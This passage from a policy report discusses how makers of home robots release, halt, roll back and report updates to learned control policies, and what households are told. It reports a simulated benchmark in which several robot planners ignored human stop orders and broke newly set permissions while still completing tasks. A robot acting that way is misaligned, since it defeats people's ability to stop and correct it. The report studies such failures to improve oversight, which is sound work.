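In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues give their monitoring software a similar choice between continuing with a new version, restricting it, escalating the case and rolling back. A withdrawn version can also return to silent running for further study.

### Tesla's update 10.3

In October 2021, a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software caused false collision warnings and needless braking. Tesla halted the release, switched off a function and restored the old software, all within about a day. Claims Journal (2021) calls the update version 10.3, while Tesla's reports to NHTSA list it as firmware 2021.36.5.2.

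On Sunday 24 October, within hours of the first complaints, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available software version, or both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix, which they tested overnight. Tesla began sending out the fix on Monday morning and turned the two functions back on in cars that had installed it. On Tuesday it decided on a recall.

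In its first report to NHTSA, dated 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the corrected software. In an amended report of 22 December, it raised the total to 11,728 and said that every car had received the correction by 12 November. Tesla had 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

The cause was a broken connection between two chips, which could occur when a car woke from a mode in which one chip sleeps. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger the brakes. Engineers can find and correct a fault like this in a day because it follows from a specific sequence of events. A fault in a policy's weights may take weeks of retraining and testing to correct, so a robot maker would rely on its old version for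 much longer than Tesla did.

Tesla's first response, disabling emergency braking, prevented needless stops but also left cars unable to brake automatically for a real obstacle. A robot maker that disables a faulty collision detector faces the same problem, so it should also stop the chores that depend on the detector.

### Rules for halting a release

The maker should write its halt rules before the release begins, because engineers who have spent months on a policy can easily find a reason to wait for another day of data before stopping it.

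For serious harm, the maker can use a simple rule and halt the release after one injury that the new policy may have caused. Near misses need a threshold, because some happen under any policy. At the rate assumed earlier, one near miss per 200 robot-hours, 1,000 robots working four hours a day would record about 20 a day. Suppose the maker halts the release on any day with 30 or more. If the new policy doubles the rate, this rule has a 96% chance of stopping the release on the first full day. If the policy doesn't change the rate, the chance of a false halt is about 2% a day, or 27% over two weeks. That is acceptable for a halt, which only delays the release while engineers look at the recordings, but it would be too high for an automatic rollback.

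The rule has to run on the maker's servers, because a single robot would record a near miss only about every 50 days, too rarely to distinguish a bad policy from chance. Robots also need to check with the server immediately before installing an update. Otherwise, a robot that downloaded the policy on Monday and went offline before a halt on Tuesday could still install it on Friday. Any engineer on duty should be able to order a halt, but resuming the release should require a review by people who did not develop the policy.

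### Keeping the old version on the robot

A robot can return to its old policy quickly if it stores two copies of its software. The usual method works like this:

1. The robot runs the old version from storage slot A while it downloads the new one into slot B.
2. It verifies the new version's checksum and the maker's digital signature.
3. On the charger, with an empty gripper, it changes a setting that selects slot B and restarts.
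4. If the new version fails to start or fails a self-test, the robot restarts from slot A.
5. If the new version starts properly, the old one stays in slot A, and the maker can switch back to it later without another download.

Step 4 deals with failed installations, the only case in which UN Regulation No. 156 requires a way to reverse an update. Step 5 is needed when a policy installs correctly but makes a robot behave badly.

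Two slots are too few for a maker that releases weekly, because each update overwrites the older copy. If a fault takes three weeks to notice, both stored versions may have it. The robot should therefore also keep a copy of the last version that had a full safety assessment. A policy with 3 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, so storage space is unlikely to prevent this.

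Restoring the old weights alone is not enough to reverse an update. *Physical AI*, in an example about vial-handling robots, warns that combining new weights with an old convention for expressing actions can produce unintended movements. Restoring old weights while keeping a new convention carries the same risk. The maker should restore a complete configuration that it has validated, check the calibration and run a physical acceptance test before the robot returns to service. In a home, the test could have the robot move its arm through a few positions and lift a plastic cup before it handles any glasses.

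*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, recommends treating rollback as a tested recovery procedure. Rollback is worth rehearsing because it can fail. In a simulation, Qin and colleagues activated upgrades on a robot, then introduced sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions. Rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts, over five runs of 48 attempts each. When they recalculated the results without the pre-activation check that recovery would still be possible, the success rate fell to 58.3%. These figures don't predict how often rollback would fail on a real robot, but the drop suggests that a promotion gate should also test rollback.

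### Why the gate comes before rollback

A second simulated study from the same group, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), directly compared a promotion gate with rollback. The comparison used one task from robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In this task, two arms together insert a peg into a hole.

The robot's skill modules, which are small learned policies, trained for 13 rounds, and each round produced a candidate version. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the team replaced the candidate with a deliberately worsened one by adding random noise to its weights. It repeated this in four runs with different random seeds, which gave 12 worsened candidates for each of three release methods:

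- **No protection:** every candidate went into service.
- **Gate:** the candidate and the version in service each made 30 fresh attempts. The candidate replaced the old version only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower.
- **Rollback:** every candidate went into service, but the system restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

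Without protection, a worsened candidate lowered the reward by 14.5% on average. Further training usually made up the loss after about one round, though in one case the reward did not recover in the time available. The gate blocked all 12 worsened candidates. The rollback detector caught nine of the 12, with no false alarms, and all three misses came in the same run.

The gate's perfect score means little, because the team chose enough noise to push the candidates well past the 10% threshold, with measured losses of 16% to 36%. The gate's refusal of 22.5% of the candidates without added noise is more informative. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse and nobody checked which candidates were sound. The share refused was zero in two of the runs, and 40% and 50% in the others.

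The rollback detector missed three candidates because it measured their losses as 6%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all within its 15% tolerance. In a follow-up test with seven noise levels, it never triggered at the five lowest, although the loss at one of them averaged nearly 13%. It would also miss a slow decline. If the reward fell by 5% every round, each round's reward would be about 10% below the median of the previous three rounds, so the detector would not trigger even as the policy lost 40% of its reward over ten rounds.

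Qin and colleagues put the gate first because it tests a candidate before it goes into service, while a rollback detector can react only after performance has dropped. In a home, that drop could mean a broken glass or a burn. Rollback is still necessary because some faults will pass the gate. A gate with 30 attempts, for example, would almost certainly miss a harmful contact that occurs once in 20,000 robot-hours.

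The comparison is small. The misses cluster, so the 12 worsened candidates amount to little more than four independent observations. With one blind run out of four, the true share of blind runs could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Results on this task also vary greatly by chance. Elsewhere in the study, three runs of the same method reached peak success rates of 23%, 70% and 73%. Random noise probably damages a policy more evenly than a real update does, since a real update may cause trouble only in homes with glass tables, for example.

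### Robots that cannot simply stop

An emergency stop suits a robot with empty hands and a stable base. In other situations, stopping can cause the injury.

| Situation | If the motors lose power | If the robot freezes | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid is standing | It may fall on someone | It must keep balancing | Sit or kneel, then switch off |
| It is holding a hot pan | The arm may sink or the grip loosen | The pan may stay within a child's reach | Put the pan down, then stop |
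| It is supporting a person who is standing up | The person may fall | The person is stuck halfway | Keep supporting and help them sit down |
| Its gripper has caught a child's sleeve | The gripper may stay closed | The sleeve stays caught | Open the gripper, then stop |

The safe state depends on what the robot is doing, so the maker has to define and test one for each kind of task. The maker also has to decide which software will bring the robot to that state, because the new policy may be the source of the danger. Qin and colleagues cite an older design called Simplex, which pairs an unverified controller with a well-verified one and switches to the verified one when a monitored condition requires it. In a home robot, the verified controller could hold a pan level and lower it slowly until a sensor registers a surface, but finding a free place on a crowded worktop takes a learned policy.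 Every new policy should therefore pass a separate test of putting things down safely when interrupted.

The robosuite study also shows how a safety mechanism can appear to work perfectly by stopping the robot. Its filter checked each movement against limits on speed and position. The robot received deliberately unsafe commands in 50 attempts per task, with and without the filter. On the five tasks with one arm, the filter removed 98% to 100% of violations. On the task with two arms, it removed only 35% because it tracked just the first arm.

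No attempt succeeded with the filter on, but on five of the six tasks none had succeeded without it either, and on four of those five an untrained policy controlled the arm. On the sixth task, success fell from 2% to zero, a difference of one attempt in 50. The better evidence against the filter is that it discarded the robot's entire movement in 75% to 100% of steps. The team had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and the filter replaced the command with zeros whenever the arm came near the zone.

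Qin and colleagues conclude that developers should first check that a filter allows a movement known to be good, and always report task success along with violations. Tests of a home robot's filter also need to measure what happened to the object or person the robot was holding when the filter intervened.

Switching policies in the middle of a job is also risky. In another part of the study, control passed on a fixed schedule between four policies, each trained separately on the whole peg task. They often inserted the peg, but it was still in place at the end of only about 2% of those attempts, compared with 73% when one policy kept control throughout. In a later test, whichever policy had inserted the peg stayed in control, and the share rose from 7% to 57%. The experiment did not involve restoring an old version, and successive versions of one policy would probably work together better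 than four separately trained policies. Still, the results are a reason to bring the robot to the safe state first and restore the old policy afterwards, when the robot is on its charger and holding nothing.

### Testing whether a robot responds to upgrades and orders

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people can keep control of a robot when something changes, whereas most robot benchmarks measure whether it finishes its task. It tested four planners in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. There were 125 scenarios, 25 each for forbidden actions, worsening conditions, failures, upgrades and human orders. Only one planner had explicit checks for permissions, versions and orders.

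In the upgrade scenarios, a software version or its permissions changed during a task. The planner had to detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions and continue only if they allowed the plan. In the override scenarios, a person told the robot to stop or changed what it was allowed to do.

| Planner | Upgrades noticed | Rate of breaking new permissions | Human orders noticed | Human orders obeyed | Tasks completed, all scenarios |
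|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explicit checks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Chooses the most feasible action | 68% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Considers only task success | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Writes its own control code | 40% | 47% | 56% | 40% | 88% |

The three planners without explicit checks completed every task in the upgrade scenarios, so they would have scored perfectly on a test of task success alone. The fourth planner's lead is unsurprising, because it had the checks that the benchmark tests for, but it scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan after an upgrade. The others scored 0.

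The recovery results are less useful because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios did not test recovery hard enough. These included missed grasps, blocked paths and timeouts. All four planners scored almost perfectly for dealing with failures at the right level, yet completed fewer than half of the tasks. The team lists how often a system needs rollback as a possible measure but did not use it in the experiment. Two of the planners were simplified imitations of published designs, and the team built the other two for comparison. Nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in service.

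An authority could adapt the idea for physical robots. A tester would order the robot to stop while it carried a full cup past a dummy, then record how long it took to stop, how much it spilled and where the cup ended up. The tester would repeat this for every new policy, because changing how the robot grips or moves can also change how it stops.

### What the old version does not bring back

Rollback restores a robot's earlier files, including its model weights, but it does not undo physical harm such as a burn or a broken bowl. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes rollback from physical compensation, meaning the repairs and other actions that have to follow a real collision.

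In February 2021, owners of iRobot's Roomba i7 and s9 robot vacuums complained that after an update their machines bumped into furniture, got lost and failed to find the charger. iRobot said a corrective update might take several weeks (Griffin, 2021, *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*). In the meantime, it worked with affected customers to restore their old software. IFLScience quotes one anonymous owner whose machine still spun around and hit furniture after the rollback. This one complaint doesn't establish the cause, which may have been a different fault.

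Memory may cause trouble after a rollback. A second survey titled *Physical AI* warns that a restarted robot can retain outdated memory or safety assumptions that no longer hold. For example, the robot may have noted under the new policy that a cupboard door needs a hard push, which was true with that policy's grip but not with the old one's. ROBO-COP marks such notes as unverified after a change of policy. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* mentions restoring a memory snapshot, but in a home this would also delete what the family had told the robot since the snapshot, such as that the baby now sleeps in the study. Each note should therefore record who or what wrote it and under which policy, so that the robot can keep the family's instructions and recheck its own conclusions.

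The home may also have changed. During three weeks on the new policy, the robot may have stacked glasses three high in a cupboard, and the old policy may never have learned to unstack them. The household may have bought a glass table, or the faster movements may have worn the gripper. The old policy's test results predate these changes, so they are weaker evidence than when it was last in service.

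People also adapt to an update. If the new policy always paused the arm when someone reached across the table, a family may have stopped waiting for the arm to pass. After the rollback, the arm no longer pauses, and they may reach into its path out of habit. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, and a simple precaution is to run the restored policy at reduced speed for the first few days.

### When the old version has a security hole

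Reversing an update may remove a security fix. In August 2026 a researcher described how an attacker within Bluetooth range could take control of Unitree's G1 humanoid, including its movement and cameras. Unitree had already fixed part of the vulnerability in its cloud service in July, and on 1 September it released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). If an owner went back to the earlier robot software, the cloud fix would remain but the robot would lose the protection added in September.

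If a maker combines a security fix and a new policy in one package, and the policy makes the robot swing its arm at children, the maker may have to choose between leaving the policy in place and removing the fix that stops strangers from controlling the robot. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, requires makers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible. The Act's main duties apply from December 2027.

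A home robot's policy and system software need separate version numbers and storage slots, so that the maker can restore last month's policy and keep this month's security fixes. Many devices refuse to install software below a minimum version, which stops attackers from bringing back a known vulnerability. The maker has to set this minimum separately for the policy and the system software, because a single minimum for the whole package would block the safe old policy along with the unsafe old system.

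Keeping policy weights separate from system software adds some testing, because a robot that returns to old weights may run them on newer software they have never been used with. Each security patch should therefore pass its short test of outputs and timing with the current policy and with every older policy the robot keeps in reserve.

Sometimes the security flaw is in the policy itself. If a printed pattern on a T-shirt can make the robot open its gripper, the maker may have to change the weights to fix the flaw, which makes the security update a behavioural update too. The maker could first disable the chores in which an open gripper would be dangerous, then test the new weights as it would any other policy. Going back to an older version would help only if that version had passed a test with the same pattern.

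## Reporting updates and incidents to authorities

In the same week, a child in Ohio and a child in Lyon suffer serious burns after robots running the faster policy knock over cups of coffee. The maker can restore the old version within a day, but it also has to work out which authorities to tell. Forrest and Caravello (2026) point out in *Year of the Robot* that no single US legal scheme covers robots. In both countries the main duties come from consumer product law, and legislators wrote most of it for products that don't change after sale.

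### The US duty to report a hazard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for goods used in and around the home. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a maker, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC "immediately" about certain dangers. The two triggers that matter most for a home robot are information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

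The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The law can require a report even if no one has been injured. Whether a hazard is substantial depends partly on how many defective products are in use, and a fault in a shared policy is in every robot that runs it.

The rules also list safety-related design changes among the information a company should evaluate. So if a maker retrains a robot's policy because the arm swings too close to people's faces, the maker's reasons for the change may be evidence of a reportable defect.

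The first report identifies the product, the possible defect and the injury or risk. A fuller report adds details such as the number of units and the changes made to correct the defect. The rules date from 1978 and don't require a software version. Failing to report can cost a company up to $120,000 per violation and up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

Other households may never hear of the company's report. Section 6(b) of the Act generally bars the CPSC from publishing it unless the company agrees, the agency takes formal action or settles, or the agency finds that public health and safety require disclosure. Families can post their own reports on the agency's public website, SaferProducts.gov.

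### Software recalls at the CPSC

The CPSC has handled dangerous software before. In May 2014 it announced a recall of 440,000 Nest Protect smoke alarms. Owners could silence the alarm with a wave of the hand, but other nearby movements could also silence it and so delay the warning of a real fire. There were no reported incidents. Nest disabled the feature with an automatic update to alarms that were online.

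The recall of the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric skateboard, took longer. In November 2022 the CPSC warned people to stop riding it, but the maker, Future Motion, did not agree to a recall until September 2023. The recall covered about 300,000 boards and followed reports of four deaths. On newer models, the remedy was a software update that makes the board buzz when it nears its limits.

In both cases engineers could identify a specific function and change it. Investigating a learned policy would require robots, test homes and the maker's data, and the CPSC has limited resources. It oversees about 15,000 kinds of product on a budget of roughly $150 million a year. In May 2025 President Trump removed three of its five commissioners, and by the end of August only the acting chairman remained. The agency can agree on a recall with a willing company fairly quickly, but it must go through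 formal proceedings to compel an unwilling one.

### Three EU laws with different triggers

The maker has to notify the French authorities of the burn in Lyon under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation. Article 20 covers accidents in which a product causes death or serious harm to someone's health, whether permanent or temporary. The maker reports through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway, "without undue delay" after learning of the accident, but the article sets no number of days. Article 20 also applies to consumer products that have their own EU safety law, such as machinery.

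EU product law separately requires a maker that has reason to believe its product is dangerous to correct it and inform the authorities immediately, even if no one has been hurt. A similar duty applies to machinery that does not comply with the rules and presents a risk. The maker has to judge whether this duty applies, which is harder when no standard defines how closely a robot's arm may pass a child.

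The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover only security. A maker must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. These reports go to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If an attacker makes a robot spill the coffee, the maker must report it to these bodies as well as to the product safety authority, but the Act doesn't require a report if the new policy causes the spill without an attack.

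The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health or property. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or ten days if someone died. The duty starts in August 2028 for AI in products, and it will apply to machinery only through the Commission's delegated acts.

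Osborne Clarke warns that one incident can expose a maker to liability under several of these laws at once. A maker could still comply with them all without telling anyone which version of the policy the robot was running.

### The US order on automated-driving crashes

Vehicle regulators ask for more. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. There are two deadlines:

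- Within five days of learning of the crash, the company reports any death, any injury that sends someone to hospital, any airbag deployment, and any collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving it also reports crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.
- By the 15th of the following month, it reports less serious crashes involving automated driving. These are crashes with property damage expected to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

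An unverified complaint or a news story is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. This would work well for home robots, because a maker could not delay its report by disputing a parent's account. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA confirms that it is keeping the order in its current form while it plans a permanent regulation. It received fourteen public comments, most of which were supportive but proposed changes. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra burden. It also declined to collect total fleet mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare technologies. It can request mileage during an investigation.

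That reasoning holds for a single bad crash, which deserves investigation however far the fleet has driven, but it works less well for a fault that doesn't cause a crash. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses after a software update, they hit nobody, so the order did not require a report.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the automation version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three, but a researcher comparing crashes before and after an update may find the version blacked out.

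### In-service reporting under the UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 185 (2026) on automated driving requires makers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In comments on the draft of the parallel global technical regulation, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three levels of reporting: timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

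The third level is the most useful for learned behaviour because a trend can come to light before anyone is hurt, though how useful it is will depend on the details. A draft guidance document from May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, provides reporting templates and defines the thresholds for critical occurrences, but it cannot create new obligations.

Carmakers consider some of the thresholds too low. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents them in the United States, objects that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and that a car may need towing because of minor sensor damage. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's order. For home robots, though, even minor injuries may be worth reporting. A small cut from a broken glass suggests that the robot drops glasses near people, and the next one could cause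 a worse injury.

In October the European Commission presented research to the UN working group on "leading indicators", measures such as near misses that can give warning before a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832. The distance between a robot's arm and a person could be a similar measure. But the results show only that crashes look different from ordinary driving, not that a rise in near misses after an update predicts a rise in injuries. These indicators and in-service reporting are on the agenda for the December meeting in The Hague, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

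### Near misses and changes that hurt nobody

Suppose the faster policy makes the arm pass within two centimetres of a toddler's eye, without touching the child. The duty to report depends on the regime:

| Regime | First report due | Does the near miss require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer law, section 15(b) | 24 hours, after any investigation | Only if it reasonably supports a finding of a defect or serious risk |
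| EU accident reports | Without undue delay | No |
| EU duty on dangerous products | Immediately | Only if it gives the maker reason to think the robot dangerous |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | No, but makers may report security near misses voluntarily |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No |
| NHTSA's order, for cars | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | No |
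| UN Regulation No. 185, for cars | Promptly, for critical occurrences | Possibly, as part of a trend in a periodic report |

In the United States and the EU, enough near misses can oblige a maker to report a dangerous product. But the maker decides when there are enough, and the authority has no figures with which to question that decision. Makers do not have to report a change in behaviour, such as a faster arm, under these duties unless they see a danger in it. China's rules for vehicle updates, by contrast, require makers to file each update before sending it.

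Medical device law offers two better triggers for reporting. Under the UK regulator MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, a manufacturer must report an incident that might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health if it happened again. The incident with the robot's arm beside the toddler's eye would meet that test.

The other trigger is an increase in how often incidents occur. Pharma Deutschland (2022), a trade association, explains that EU law on diagnostic tests requires a trend report when incidents or expected wrong results show a statistically significant increase over what the maker's technical documentation predicts. A robot maker could likewise have to state in advance how many near misses it expects per 1,000 robot-hours, and notify the authority if a new policy significantly exceeds that figure. The maker must not be free to raise the expected figure with each release,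 because it could then avoid ever having to report an increase.

### Why counts need robot-hours

During a staged release, the old policy runs on far more robots than the new one. In this invented example, 1,000 of the 10,000 robots have the faster policy, and every robot works four hours a day for two weeks. The maker counts light contacts, in which the arm touches someone without injuring them:

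| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Robot-hours | 504,000 | 56,000 |
| Light contacts | 25 | 8 |
| Light contacts per 100,000 robot-hours | 5.0 | 14.3 |

The new policy touches people almost three times as often as the old one, even though its total number of contacts is lower. If the two policies were equally risky, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of the new one accounting for eight or more of the 33 contacts. Consumer Reports similarly argues that crash counts without miles driven cannot support an informed judgement of car safety.

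Robot-hours can mislead too, particularly when an update makes the robot faster. Suppose both policies break one glass per 1,000 table clearings, but the old one clears three tables an hour and the new one clears four. Breakages per robot-hour then rise by a third, although the household loses no more glasses for the same work. The maker should therefore report completed jobs as well as hours.

### A report for each update

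A useful update report would come in two parts. The maker would file the first before the release and the second after each stage. For the faster policy, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | From 4.1 to 4.2, with checksums; last full assessment was of 3.0 |
| Purpose and expected change | Clear tables faster; usual arm speed near the table rises from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second |
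| Tests passed | 48 of 50 chores, and all trials with a seated dummy |
| Tests failed or undecided | Full cups: failed once, passed after retraining. Opening doors: undecided |
| Groups and dates | 20 staff homes from 1 March, 100 volunteers from 8 March, 1,000 homes from 22 March |
| Exposure in the latest stage | 56,000 robot-hours, including 5,600 in homes with toddlers; number of jobs by chore |
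| Incidents by version | Light contacts per 100,000 robot-hours: 5.0 with 4.1, 14.3 with 4.2; injuries and near misses listed separately |
| Reversals | Halted on 5 April; 998 robots back on 4.1 by 7 April, two offline |

This differs from the record that UN Regulation No. 156 requires, which the maker keeps and which describes the update only up to its release. Makers are most likely to resist the entry for failed tests. It matters because a maker that retrains and retests until a policy passes will sometimes pass a bad one by luck, and the authority can judge that risk only if it knows how many attempts the maker made.

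The authority would have to define a near miss, for example as an arm moving faster than 0.3 metres per second within five centimetres of a person. Otherwise a maker could lower its reported rate by choosing a shorter distance. Someone also needs to check the figures. NHTSA compares crash reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but few such records exist for incidents in homes. NHTSA rejected independent verification partly because it would delay urgent reports. A summary of a two-week stage is less urgent, so an auditor could check a sample of it against the robots' logs.

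None of this should delay reporting a serious injury. A five-day deadline like NHTSA's would suit home robots, provided the report names the policy version and the authority can publish that name.

### Trade secrets, recordings and too many reports

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that safety documents and incident reports could reveal a company's technical approach to competitors. The concern is fair for a full safety case, which explains design choices and test methods, but the update report above contains no weights, training data or network design. A competitor would learn from it how fast the arm moves, which it could also measure by buying a robot.

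The Alliance's point about lawsuits is stronger. In the United States, injured people can demand a company's internal documents, and a candid analysis of a near miss may become evidence against the company that wrote it. Engineers who expect this may write less down. Lawmakers could bar courts from treating near-miss reports as admissions of fault, but still let them use the underlying logs and recordings. That would give up some evidence in individual cases in exchange for earlier warnings.

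Privacy is a harder problem in homes than on roads. Forrest and Caravello describe how an engineer tinkering with his own robot vacuum in February 2026 found a flaw that gave him access to live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from about 7,000 machines. An authority that collected video of every near miss would create another store of such recordings. It doesn't need the video, because the robot can measure distance and speed itself and send only those measurements. Video should leave the home only after a serious incident, with the household's agreement or under a legal order.

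Neighbours may guess which family was involved if a report's figures show a single incident in a small town, in a home with a toddler and someone who uses a walking frame. The public version should therefore combine small groups. The maker also has to know which homes have toddlers to report their robot-hours separately. It could ask households during setup instead of inferring this from camera images.

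The objection about volume is right if each near miss needs its own report. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year under its order, each taking about two hours of company time. At the rate assumed earlier of one near miss per 200 robot-hours, the fleet of 10,000 robots would have 200 near misses a day, or 73,000 a year. Its maker alone would send more than seven times as many reports as NHTSA expects from all the companies under its order.

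Summaries by version avoid this. A maker that updates weekly would describe about 50 releases a year, and software could fill in most of the figures from the robots' logs. Medical device law already lets makers use periodic summaries for some well-understood incidents. The CPSC would still need staff to read the summaries and follow up on any worrying ones. A standard electronic format would let them sort releases by change in incident rate.

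## What households are told, may refuse and can claim

A report to an authority does not reach the family whose table the robot clears. The faster policy speeds up the arm by as much as 60%, and nobody can see the change until the robot starts work. People decide how close to sit based on how the robot has behaved before, so they need to be told about the change before they next sit beside it.

### A notice that names the change

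| Notice | What a parent can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Version 4.2 is installed" | Nothing, without looking up the version |
| "Improved table clearing" | Expect a better result, without knowing what to watch for |
| "From Tuesday, the arm will move up to 60% faster when it clears the table, including near people who are still seated" | Move the high chair, or tell the robot to wait until everyone has left |
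| "The robot can now carry hot drinks. This is off until you turn it on" | Decide whether that is sensible with a toddler in the house |

UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to tell users about changed functions. The same rule for robots might not cover an update that makes the arm move faster, because clearing the table at a higher speed is still the same function.

The maker can only announce changes it knows about, so the notice should cover both the intended extra speed and the changes measured in the trials and early release groups, for example that the arm now passes closer to seated people.

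A maker that updates weekly could send 50 notices a year, and most families would stop reading them. It would be better to send one only when measured behaviour has changed by a set amount, such as a 10% rise in arm speed near people, or when the robot starts handling a new kind of object. The maker should measure the change since the last notice, so that a series of small increases also triggers one.

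### People who did not buy the robot

Makers usually have contact details only for the buyer. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the company emails important news about an order to one address and takes no responsibility if the customer doesn't check it. That is reasonable for an order, but a safety notice sent the same way would miss most of the household.

A carer who visits twice a week to help an older man may have learned that the robot's arm pauses when she leans across to steady him while it clears his plate. An update since her last visit may have changed this, and she has no app or contract with the maker through which she would be told. The household should be able to add her phone number to the list for notices. The robot could also announce the change aloud each time it clears a table during the first two weeks, which would reach guests too. Small children and people with dementia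 may not understand or remember an announcement, so in their homes the maker should hold back a new ability until a parent or carer agrees to it.

The Chinese robot maker EngineAI (2026) requires an adult to accompany minors throughout, under the agreement for the app that controls its robots. The agreement also advises pregnant women and people with slow reactions, including older people, not to operate a robot alone. These rules apply to whoever operates the robot, but when a robot works by itself, the person at risk may be someone sitting nearby.

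### How people react when an assistant changes

The available studies are about chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the removal of erotic roleplay from the companion app Replika with posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but the Replika update brought more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion altogether. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or voice assistant, but less than a pet.

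Small changes can also unsettle people. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 16.73% of the discussions it analysed in a Reddit community for people with AI companions were about updates and loss, and that some members had found ways to detect subtle differences between versions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) proposes that even an improvement can upset users if it seems to damage the relationship, for example if the AI becomes capable enough to be in love with many users at once.

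People who post about an AI partner are not typical of people who want a robot for housework, so these figures don't predict how robot owners will react. Some owners will probably still become attached, since 1X advertises that NEO will hold conversations. Practical reliance on the robot probably matters more. A blind person may have learned exactly where the robot puts the cups, and if an update made it arrange them more neatly, the kitchen would be harder for that person to use. None of these studies measured that kind of loss.

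### What makers' terms allow

Under EngineAI's agreement, users can choose whether to update, but some functions may be restricted or stop working if they don't. The agreement doesn't distinguish security fixes from new abilities. It also makes the user responsible for the robot's behaviour, on the grounds that the user's commands determine it. That is defensible when a person steers the robot through an app, but it would make little sense if a learned policy determined the robot's movements.

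Under Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* (2025), a buyer who rejects the terms may not use the robot vacuum's software, but can get a refund by returning the machine promptly. This is a fair choice when the vacuum is new, but it is of little use when an update changes how the machine behaves two years later. Unitree Robotics reserves the right to revise the terms for its robot dogs without prior notice.

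1X's pre-order terms do not mention software updates. Customers see the full terms of sale only when they buy, and can get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. Anyone who wants to know whether they can refuse an update should ask before that period ends.

EU law has a better rule for apps and streaming services. If the provider makes a change that leaves the consumer more than slightly worse off, the consumer can end the contract without charge within 30 days, unless the provider lets them keep the old version. The rule does not cover software sold as part of a physical product, so it would not help robot owners.

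### The case for and against refusal

If a policy sometimes makes a robot swing its arm at children's faces, every day the robot runs that policy puts people who had no say, including visiting children, at risk. A mandatory update removes the hazard from every robot that is online.

It also keeps the fleet on one version. Suppose that each week 2% of the households still updating decide to stay on their current version. After 50 weekly releases, about 6,400 of the 10,000 robots would be running 50 different old versions, with between 74 and 200 robots on each. At four hours of use a day, each group would need between 75 and 200 days to collect the 60,000 robot-hours that can rule out a rate of one harmful contact per 20,000 hours. The maker would also have to test each security patch with 50 old policies.

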